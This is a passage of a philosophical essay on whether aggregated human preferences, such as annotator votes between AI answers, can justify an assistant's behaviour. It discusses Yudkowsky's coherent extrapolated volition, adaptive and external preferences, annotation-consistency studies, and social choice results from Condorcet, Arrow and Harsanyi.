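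Lillehammer contrasts this with colour. We can define red by how things look to normal people in ordinary light because it is useful to have colour words that most people can apply, and we can take that purpose for granted. We cannot take a purpose for granted in the same way when choosing conditions to determine which purposes are worth having.

Lillehammer grants that believers in independent reasons also have to stop explaining somewhere. He replies that they can consistently stop at a basic fact about what is worth pursuing, because they already believe in such facts. This seems right, but it does not refute someone who holds that informed reflection has a basic authority of its own. That person only has to admit that this authority does not come from anyone's preferences, actual or idealised. A defender who says that people would favour A if they were better informed has to admit the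 same.

### Norms that depend on what people actually think

Some standards do depend on people's actual attitudes rather than idealised ones. Smith discusses Foot's example of the etiquette rule that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the same way. Someone who replies in the first person has broken the rule even if following it would serve no desire of hers. The rule doesn't depend on what fully informed people would think about letters. Nicholas Southwood uses this kind of dependence to distinguish conventional judgements, which rest at least partly on a practice that people take their group to have, from moral judgements, which need not.

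Shared arrangements such as queueing are the most plausible case of a group's attitudes binding someone who does not share them. A person who would rather allocate theatre tickets by lottery still ought to join the queue, because the others are waiting their turn and she would be taking advantage of them if she pushed in. Her obligation does not depend on whether well-informed people would choose queueing.

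Such norms have limited authority. A norm of etiquette in one country does not govern people elsewhere, and a norm can exist and still be unjust, like a rule that women eat last. The hundred people who voted on a screen also had no practice in common, and none of them was relying on the others to follow one. If the advice service's staff have a long-settled practice of not giving callers verdicts on moral questions, the social norm supports the dissenter.

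### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes using humanity's idealised wishes as the initial goal of a superintelligent AI. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up together for longer. It would act where these wishes agree, and would extrapolate and interpret them only in ways that people would themselves want. The essay does not explain how to build such a system.

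Hume would have let a few good judges set the standard, whereas Yudkowsky would extrapolate everyone's preferences. He strongly dislikes the idea of giving more weight to wise and kind people, because someone would have to decide who they are and because the best people alive may not be good enough.

Where wishes conflict, Yudkowsky considers how strongly people hold a wish, how far it contradicts their other wishes ("muddle"), how unpredictable the extrapolation is ("spread") and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now ("distance"). A weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. He also thinks it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand,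 the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill our lives with them. Later in the essay he doubts whether such rules should be built in from the start, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design with something better.

He accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case the AI should shut down safely rather than force an answer. He hopes for better because many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor thinking or impulses that people would rather not have. He also suggests that hatreds cancel each other out while the wishes of people who love everyone add up, like light in a laser. The essay offers no evidence that billions of extrapolated wishes would behave this way.

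A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a modern computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. Learning about computers can give people new wants as well as help them get what they already wanted, so a hunter-gatherer who "knew more" might have somebody else's wishes. Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection by asking whether Fred, his own example of a hunter-gatherer, would recognise the educated people he might become. He answers that the AI should be more cautious the further the extrapolated Fred is from the present one. This caution limits the damage from a bad extrapolation, but it does not establish that a distant wish still belongs to Fred.

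The proposal could also be dangerous for minorities. Yudkowsky imagines that 80 per cent of people turn out to be selfish, even after extrapolation. They might let anyone create conscious beings on a computer and torture them, or they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to write a bill of rights into the design to prevent it. If he wrote down ten rights, he says, he would get at least three wrong. He also argues that if members of al-Qaeda were programming the AI, we would want them to leave out their own principles, so he should leave out his. As a safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI but not change what it does.

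The al-Qaeda comparison is a good reason for programmers to distrust their own convictions. It is a weaker reason to leave the 20 per cent unprotected, because programmers who let a majority remove a minority's rights have also made a moral choice on everyone's behalf. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He rejects the suggestion that the AI should follow each person's wishes separately, on the grounds that a collective process could later choose an individual one, but not the reverse. That may be a good reason to begin collectively if nobody is sure which is right, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the collective process wrongs her from the start.

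Lillehammer's question also applies here, because somebody has to choose the first method of extrapolation. Yudkowsky plans to use that method to work out which method people would prefer, and then replace it with that one. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later restatement, he describes combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species, meaning the settled views people might reach on reflection, and says that the designers would not directly impress their own values on the AI. But different starting methods might lead to different final ones, each preferred by its own standards. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in the 2004 essay and accepts it as long as the result is a good place to live. The method being tested cannot settle whether the result meets that condition.

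Yudkowsky writes that "a CEV has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He presents the proposal as a fair way to use enormous power, which is closer to a claim of legitimacy than of moral authority. He sets much stricter limits on what people may do to one another. In his view, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, and so should a politician who claims to be carrying out that person's real wishes.

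### Judging a claim about what people would want

Suppose the developer says that the forty would have preferred A if they had understood what it is like to ask for help and get an evasive answer. This is partly a prediction, which the developer could test by letting the forty hear from people who have been in that situation, giving them time to talk it over, and asking them again. If thirty of them still prefer B, the developer should drop the claim about those thirty. If the developer says they need to reflect further, it should specify how much further and what result would change its mind.

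The developer should also defend the conditions it has chosen. Supporters of B could agree that it matters to know how callers feel, but they could not be expected to accept a condition such as "free from outdated religious ideas", which settles much of the argument about assisted dying in advance. The developer can test its conditions by asking whether it would have accepted them if they had led people to B. The preferences it started from may also be open to objection, for example because people had adapted them to poor options or because they concern how *others* should live.

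It also matters whether the claim is about everyone or about most people. If most of the forty would come to agree but the dissenter would not, the developer has learned something about the others, but it still needs a separate argument to show that she is mistaken or missing a reason. If she would also come to agree, the developer presumably knows what would persuade her, so it can show her that now and let her decide.

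## Which preferences should be counted

The developer's simplest policy is to count every preference the hundred voters express, so that nobody has to judge whose preferences are good enough. But a dissenter can ask how the sixty came to prefer A and what their preferences were about. Some may have voted to annoy people who wanted B, and others may have had no view and picked an answer because the task required one. Their votes add to the total without giving her any better reason to accept the result.

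If the developer removes those votes, someone has to decide which ones to remove, and the dissenter can ask what entitles that person to decide. Removing 21 of the sixty would make B the winner by 40 to 39, so the defender has to justify the filter as well as the vote.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if the society has shaped those wants. He accepted some preferences that follow circumstances, because people also learn from experience what they like, and some deliberately train themselves to want what is possible. The fox has done neither,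 and he would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

The economist Amartya Sen thought people who have been poor or subordinate for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting more. He cited a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were notably deprived. Anyone who allocated help by counting complaints would have sent most of it to the men. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme came to the village.

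Information helped those women, but it does not always solve the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that an oppressive or addictive environment can change what people want without making them better informed. Appealing to idealised preferences may therefore leave the adapted preference in place.

Adaptation could affect either side of the vote. Some of the forty may prefer B because they have only ever heard assisted dying condemned and have given up hoping for a sympathetic verdict. It would be convenient for the developer to believe this about everyone who disagrees with it. An outsider can easily mistake contentment for adaptation, so the developer should look at what options people have had and what they choose when they get more. Nussbaum's remedy is to secure the options and leave people free to decline them. The developer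 could show the forty a compassionate verdict and ask them again, instead of deleting their votes.

### Preferences about what other people should have

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), objected to counting external preferences, which are preferences about what other people should have or do. In his example, a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose the town has a hundred voters:

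| Voters | Theatre | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| People who want it for their own use | 45 | 40 |
| People who would use neither but favour the swimmers | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 55 |

The theatre wins by five votes among the people who would use what they vote for. The other fifteen admire athletes or think the theatre is immoral, and their votes give the pool a majority of ten. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from those of people who think well of swimmers. The theatre-goers lose partly because their neighbours have a lower opinion of them or of the way they live, and Dworkin thought this denied them equal concern.

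H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody gets counted twice. A hundred people cast a hundred votes, and ignoring the fifteen would mean not counting them at all. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but the theatre-goers can still complain about the reason they lost, because it is easier to accept losing to people who want to swim than to people who think you shouldn't have a theatre.

That complaint is much weaker if the fifteen voted for the pool because disabled children in the town need it. External preferences include concern for others as well as contempt for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a parent's concern for a child and a feminist's wish to uphold a norm of equality, and it would be strange to exclude those. Dworkin argued for rights rather than for striking votes from the count, because he thought people's personal and external preferences are often too mixed for any ballot to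 separate, as when a white student wants white classmates for his own comfort. Rights protect people from the decisions that are most likely to depend on external preferences.

Suppose that 25 of the sixty would never ask an assistant such a question but think other people should hear a verdict. If all forty supporters of B want it for their own use, B wins by 40 to 35 among the people who would read the answers. Whether to exclude the 25 depends on what the vote is for. If the developer claims to be giving users what they want, it should exclude them. If it claims that the hundred were making a rule for a shared assistant, as in Coyne's comparison with a legislature, then they had to consider what other people should read, and the 25 should count. But then the dissenter can ask why these hundred people were entitled to make rules for her.

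### Malice and the case for laundering

The economist John Harsanyi defended a utilitarian ethics that adds up how far people's preferences are satisfied. In a 1977 essay, he excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, but still counted the other preferences of the people who hold them. Without the exclusion, the enjoyment of a large enough crowd could justify almost any cruelty. If ten thousand spectators each gain one unit of satisfaction from humiliating a person who loses a thousand, the total favours humiliating him. Harsanyi argued that our obligation to help people get what they want comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another out of spite.

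This principle cannot come from the count itself, since the spectators would vote against it. It is also hard to apply, because a vote for A looks the same whether the voter thinks A is honest or hopes A will upset religious callers.

"Laundering Preferences" (1986), by the political theorist Robert Goodin, makes a general case for filtering the preferences that go into a collective decision. Constitutional rights filter the outputs by blocking certain decisions whatever the majority wants. Goodin argued that people's own preferences conflict, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't may prefer that others ignore the craving. He also argued that we count preferences out of respect for people, and that this respect gives us little reason to count a preference for degrading them. People also often launder their own preferences, because in public debate they have to give reasons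 others might accept, and few are willing to argue openly from spite.

Critics call laundering paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people for their own good. They are right when it discounts what a poor woman says she wants because someone else thinks she should want more. Excluding malice is not paternalistic, because it protects other people, though an official could abuse the exclusion by treating honest disapproval as hatred. The smoker's case is paternalistic unless the second wish is really her own. Laundering through debate is the easiest kind to defend, since people revise their own preferences, but annotators usually work alone and do not have to justify their choices to anyone.

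### Answers that express no settled attitude

Some survey answers, known as non-attitudes, do not express a preference. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have differed more after four years than after two, but they differed about as much after two years as after four. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on these issues and that most of the others answered almost at random. Christopher Achen later objected that vague questions can make people with real opinions look inconsistent.

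The effect of non-attitudes on the vote depends on whether they lean one way. Suppose thirty of the hundred voters had no view. If they split evenly between A and B, the other seventy favoured A by 45 to 25, so the official result understates A's support among people who had a view. But if all thirty clicked on A because it was shorter, the people who had a view favoured B by 40 to 30.

Recent experiments suggest that many annotators' preferences are weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they did so in only 17 of 29, not much better than chance, though the sample is tiny.

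In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice in 91 per cent of the 200 cases. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate". This shows that people remember little of a choice between texts that do not matter to them. The participants may still have had a preference when they chose, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

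### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences before asking how to combine them. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings by about 1,500 people from 75 countries, they found 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot.

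One of the constructed preferences resembles the choice between A and B. An annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. That is weak evidence that people have real attitudes on moral questions, because the researchers based the classification partly on whether people could have a preference on the subject. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the figures do not show how common non-attitudes are.

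Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result comes from a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, compared with random sets of requests that the person had rated, and treated high variation as inconsistency. They then simulated panels of five annotators and report that filtering out the inconsistent people changed the majority's judgement of whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests.

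That figure is hard to reconcile with the details in their appendix, where they divide the annotators at the median, so the filter removes about half of them. Compared with panels drawn from the whole group, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different majority on 17 of the 150 requests (11 per cent), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7 per cent). The 18.6 per cent may be the sum of the two. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, on which a small change can reverse the majority, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary requests.

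The measure of inconsistency is also questionable because the requests on a theme differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates a mild question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 90 can look less consistent than someone who rates everything on the subject about 80. This may partly explain why the more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Keeping only that half would raise the overall average by about half as much. A developer who did so would be favouring stricter judges, even if it called the change quality control. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

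### When several answers are acceptable

Forcing people to choose the best answer can exaggerate their disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked Malaysian participants whether each of three AI answers was acceptable. For example, if someone asks when Malaysia became independent, a reasonable answer could be 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and for 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A rule that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded the other acceptable ones.

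The researchers suggest that the discarded answers often reflect different cultural outlooks, and some of the participants' written reasons support this. The finding that 79 per cent of prompts had two or more answers with majority support is not evidence for it, because random choices would give a similar result. The twenty participants accepted 65 per cent of the answers they saw, and if they had done so at random, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more such answers. When the researchers required all three people to agree, the share fell to 21.5 per cent, against about 18 per cent by chance.

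The study still shows that a forced choice leaves out whether people would accept the other answer. If fifty of the sixty people who preferred A would also have accepted B, but only ten of the forty who preferred B would have accepted A, then ninety people would accept B and seventy would accept A, although A won the vote. A dissenter who hears only that sixty people preferred A may wrongly conclude that most people object to B.

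### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Even a settled and harmless preference may be a poor guide to what a person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because a ranking leaves out the reasons for it. People rank options by weighing values such as honesty and kindness, and the weights change with the situation. Suppose two voters choose the same answer, one for its honesty and the other for its brevity. They would disagree about a long, honest answer, but a reward model could not predict this from their votes.

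Sometimes a person has no ranking to report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good, but a form with two buttons would still record a preference. They also object that decision theory covers how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. They conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. Annotators' choices would then be evidence of whether an answer meets the standards.

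A defender of counting preferences can reply that their thinness is useful, because people who disagree about why an answer is good can still agree that it is better. A vote also lets each person weigh honesty against kindness in their own way. Choosing standards instead would still require a way to settle disagreements. If people disagree about whether a good assistant gives verdicts on assisted dying, they will have to bargain, vote or let someone decide, and the dissenter may lose again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept preferences as a guide in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

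This is a good reply if the vote is a way of making a decision, but it is less convincing if the vote is meant to define what is good. The defender would then have to explain why the ranking matters more than the values that produced it.

### Checks on the inputs

Someone judging a claim about the vote could check the following.

1. **What the voters were asked.** "Which answer would you rather receive?" invites personal preferences, while "Which answer should the assistant give?" invites external ones. The form should also have let people say that they were unsure or that both answers were acceptable.
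2. **Whether they would answer the same way again.** The developer can repeat the question some days later, change the wording and reverse the order of the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 ratings, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Consistency is not enough, because one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive.
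3. **Whether the developer looked at the votes or only at the reward model.** When Wu reversed 10 per cent of the preferences in a training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a high score does not show that the inputs were sound.
4. **What reasons the voters give.** A sample of explanations may reveal spite, or a liking for short answers. They are imperfect evidence, since Wu's participants readily explained choices they had not made.
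5. **What alternatives the voters have known.** If they have seen only bad examples of one kind of answer, the developer should show them better ones and ask again.
6. **Who decided which votes to exclude, and when.** The developer should fix its rules before it sees the result and publish the count with and without each exclusion. If A wins only after an exclusion that the dissenter could reasonably reject, the developer has to defend that exclusion to her.

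## What can and cannot be derived from many people's preferences

Suppose the hundred voters pass every check, so their preferences are settled, harmless and about the right question. The defender may now tell the dissenter that the group prefers A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* explains that "social preference" is partly a term of art in social choice theory. People can use it without believing that groups have minds. A social preference is what a rule produces from individual rankings, so whether the dissenter has a collective preference to defer to depends on how far those rankings determine which result is right.

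When there are only two options, people's preferences can largely settle which one wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority rule works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when people change their votes. If the vote is 60 to 40 for answer A, a dissenter who accepts those conditions has to accept that A won. But the developer chose the two answers and could have offered a third.

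### A majority that goes in a circle

Let C be an answer that expresses no view and refers the caller to a doctor. Suppose the hundred rank all three answers like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 33 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 67 to 33, and C beats A by 66 to 34. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, even though nobody in the table is being irrational. The last group, for example, might think that a caller needs a doctor or, failing that, a clear answer, and that a list of arguments is least useful.

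Whichever answer the developer uses, about two thirds of the voters prefer the same alternative to it. If the developer holds the vote in two rounds, the result depends on which pair is voted on first. If the first round is A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is B against C, the final winner is A, and if it is A against C, the final winner is B. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick the winner without changing any votes. A dissenter who is told that most people prefer A to B can reply that most people also prefer C to A.

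Cycles may be rare in practice. They are likely in large groups if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but real preferences follow patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much less common. In 1948 Duncan Black described one such pattern, in which people place the answers on a shared scale, such as from least to most committed (C, B, A), and like an answer less the further it is from their favourite. Nobody then puts B last. If the 33 people who ranked C, A, B had ranked C, B, A instead, B would have beaten A by 66 to 34 and C by 67 to 33. There is some evidence that discussion moves people towards such a shared scale, but annotators usually work alone.

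### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could do better. Instead of testing rules one at a time, he listed conditions that a rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking might have to meet. In their modern form they are:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
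3. **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How society ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
5. **No dictator.** There is nobody whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair meets all except the second. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that any rule that meets the other four will produce a cycle for some set of rankings. In some cases the cycle includes every option, so none comes first.

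A standard way to prove the theorem is to show that power shrinks into fewer and fewer hands.

1. Call a group decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do, whatever anyone else thinks. By unanimity, the whole hundred is decisive.
2. A group that gets its way on one pair against everyone else is decisive on every pair. Suppose it gets its way on A over B. Let its members rank C above A above B, while everyone else ranks both C and B above A. Society puts C above A, because everyone does, and A above B, because the group does. So it must put C above B. By independence, this can depend only on how people rank C and B, and we assumed nothing about how outsiders rank those two. The group is therefore decisive on C over B as well, and similar steps cover the other pairs.
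3. Now split a decisive group in two. Let the first part rank A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and everyone outside the group C, A, B. The whole group prefers B to C, so society does too. If society puts B above A, the second part has got its way against everyone else. If it does not, then A is at least level with B and so above C, and the first part has got its way against everyone else. By step 2, one of the two parts is decisive.
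4. Keep splitting until the decisive group has one member, who is a dictator.

Step 3 uses the same three rankings as Condorcet's cycle.

### The cost of escaping

Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, remarks that the theorem is powerful because its conditions are so reasonable. Anyone who defends a rule has to say which conditions it breaks and why that is acceptable.

Giving up unrestricted domain works if people's preferences lie along a shared scale. But a developer usually cannot know in advance whether they do. If a dissenter's preferences do not fit the scale, telling her that the rule works well when everyone's do would be a poor reply.

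Relaxing the demand for an ordering is of limited help. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only strict preferences have to be free of cycles like this, and indifference need not carry over from one pair to the next, the remaining rules are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some group can impose whatever its members agree on, and each member can veto a strict preference against her own. If the group includes all hundred voters, A and B tie, because each has supporters who can block the other. The dissenter is then protected, but the developer still has no answer.

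Unanimity is harder to give up, because a rule without it might fix the social ranking in advance, whatever people want. But Amartya Sen's liberal paradox shows that unanimity conflicts with letting each person decide some personal matters alone.

Most voting methods break independence instead. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues conclude in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that rules based on rankings have to weaken it to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. The Borda count, which some methods of training AI on preferences resemble, gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. In the table, A gets 101 points, B gets 100 and C gets 99. Suppose three of the people who ranked B, C, A switch to C, B, A. C then has 102 points and overtakes A, although nobody has changed how they rank A against C.

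Those three people might also be lying. They might like B best but rank C first because they prefer C to A, and doing so makes C win instead of A. When critics raised this kind of problem, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that every rule for picking a single winner from three or more possible winners either has a dictator or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

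The last way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more than rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), if people grade each option on a scale such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", ordering the options by median grade meets suitably restated versions of all five conditions, at least with an odd number of voters. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left this possibility out. But the voters have to mean the same thing by each grade. If there is no limit on how their standards may differ, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

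### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

Arrow left out how strongly people prefer things because he thought it meaningless to compare strengths between people. Sen showed that measuring the strength of preferences lets a rule escape Arrow's theorem only if the measurements can be compared between people.

Harsanyi, who wanted to exclude malicious preferences from the count, had offered an influential argument for adding utilities in 1955. It has three premises:

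1. Each person satisfies expected utility theory, which means that she ranks risky prospects by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by how probable they are.
2. Society's preferences satisfy it too.
3. Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. For an outcome *x* and *n* people,

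*W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)*,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking, and each weight *w* can be positive. The third premise makes society's utility depend only on the utilities of individuals. A coin toss between two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each person and for society. Only a weighted sum preserves all such averages. This does not contradict Arrow, because Harsanyi uses utilities instead of rankings and does not require the weights to stay the same when people's preferences change.

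Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. These utilities have no natural unit, so we can double all of one person's numbers and halve her weight without changing the social ranking. "Count everyone equally" is therefore undefined until we decide how much of one person's utility equals a unit of another's. We could do this by scoring each person's worst option 0 and her best option 1. Daniel Hausman objected to comparisons of this sort because they treat a person who is content with cheap food the same as someone whom only caviar satisfies. When there are only two options, this scale gives each voter one unit for getting her way, so the total equals the vote count. Someone who defends majority rule by saying that it maximises satisfaction may be relying on this scale without having argued for it.

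Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the sum need not measure total welfare even if the weights are right. The utilities in the theorem represent how people choose between gambles, and a cautious person's choices reflect her caution as well as what the outcomes are worth to her. Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and two people's utilities were the square roots of their welfare. Giving each person 25 units of welfare produces a total utility of 5 + 5 = 10. Giving one person 100 and the other nothing also produces 10, so the formula ranks the two distributions as equal, even though total welfare is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. Harsanyi thought that the risks people will take for something show how important it is to them, which is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

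The second and third premises are also open to doubt. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that if society is indifferent about which of two people receives something they both need, expected utility theory requires it to be equally indifferent to tossing a coin for it, though the coin toss seems fairer. Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest that fairness may count against an AI always giving the same answer to a controversial question. Unanimity, meanwhile, can rest on conflicting beliefs. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. All hundred voters could likewise prefer A, half because they expect it to discourage assisted dying and half because they expect the opposite.

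### Sixty small gains and forty larger losses

Suppose we can compare gains and losses between people. Each of the sixty gains 1 unit if the assistant gives A instead of B, and each of the forty loses 3. The majority's choice then lowers the total by 60:

*(60 × 1) − (40 × 3) = −60*.

If each of the forty lost only 1 unit, A would raise the total by 20. In both cases, the developer would record sixty choices of A and forty of B. This is one way the sum of people's stated preferences may fail to track their welfare, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn.

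Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that weighting each vote by the voter's stake would maximise the total. B would then win by 120 to 60. But somebody has to find out the stakes, and if the developer asks people to rate how much they care from 1 to 10, voters on both sides have a reason to say 10. Even honest ratings are hard to compare, because a person who answers 4 may care as much as another who answers 8. The developer could look for other evidence, such as whether people have faced the decision themselves or would have to read the answer aloud to callers. A dissenter who has to read the answer aloud probably has more at stake than a voter who will never use the assistant.

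Even perfect information about welfare would not settle the choice between A and B without a moral principle. Suppose that each of the sixty has a welfare level of 2 with B and 3 with A, while each of the forty has 10 with B and 7 with A. Total welfare is still 60 lower with A. A person who follows the maximin rule, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off people are, would choose A because it raises the worst-off from 2 to 3. A utilitarian who agrees about everyone's welfare would choose B because its total is higher.

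### Majorities that contradict themselves

The developer might ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he had an obligation not to do something and did it anyway.

| | He had the obligation | He did it | He is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
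| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philip Pettit called this kind of problem the discursive dilemma. In 2002 he and Christian List proved that it extends beyond majority voting. When the questions include two independent propositions and their conjunction, no rule can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements as input and treats all people alike and all propositions alike.

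The court can vote on the premises and find the defendant liable, or vote on the conclusion and clear him. An AI developer has a similar choice. Suppose people agree that the assistant should give a verdict on assisted dying if and only if there is a well-supported answer and callers want to hear it. They could divide as the judges did, with a majority believing that each condition is met and a majority opposed to giving the verdict. The developer could then justify giving the verdict by asking people about the conditions, or justify withholding it by asking them directly whether the assistant should give it.

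This matters for constitutional AI, in which developers train a system on a list of written principles. If people vote on the principles one at a time, the resulting list may commit the system to conclusions that most voters reject. The dissenter also loses the group's reason for deciding against her, which she could reasonably ask for. In the table, only Judge 1 accepts the whole argument for liability.

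A stricter threshold can prevent the inconsistency. If the court accepts a proposition only when more than two thirds of its members do, it can never accept all three parts of this contradiction. With the votes in the table, though, it would accept nothing, because no proposition has the support of more than two of the three judges.

### Riker and the will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued from results like these that we can never say an outcome is what the people want, so the idea of a popular will is empty. The same preferences can produce different outcomes under different reasonable rules, and he took Arrow's theorem to show that no rule is good enough to settle which outcome is correct. He added that some people vote strategically and others control the agenda, and we usually can't tell how much this has affected the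 outcome. Riker still valued elections because they let voters remove officials. If he was right, the developer could not claim that the public has chosen A, however large the majority.

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that Riker had assumed one view of what voting is for. If votes express judgements about the common good, there may be a right answer that does not depend on the voting rule, and the result can be evidence of it. Different rules are like instruments that sometimes give different readings. This reply supports treating the vote only as evidence, and only if voters are reliable enough, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. Coleman and Ferejohn also argued that Riker's doubts undermine his own defence of elections. If results are arbitrary, officials may lose their posts however well they behave, so the threat of removal gives them little reason to behave well.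 Riker asked only that removal be possible, but removing officials by lottery would also meet that condition.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical cases that Riker had presented as cycles or manipulation, including American disputes over slavery, and argued that they did not support Riker's argument. He also thought that reasonable voting rules usually give the same result when voters' preferences are as similar as they are in practice.

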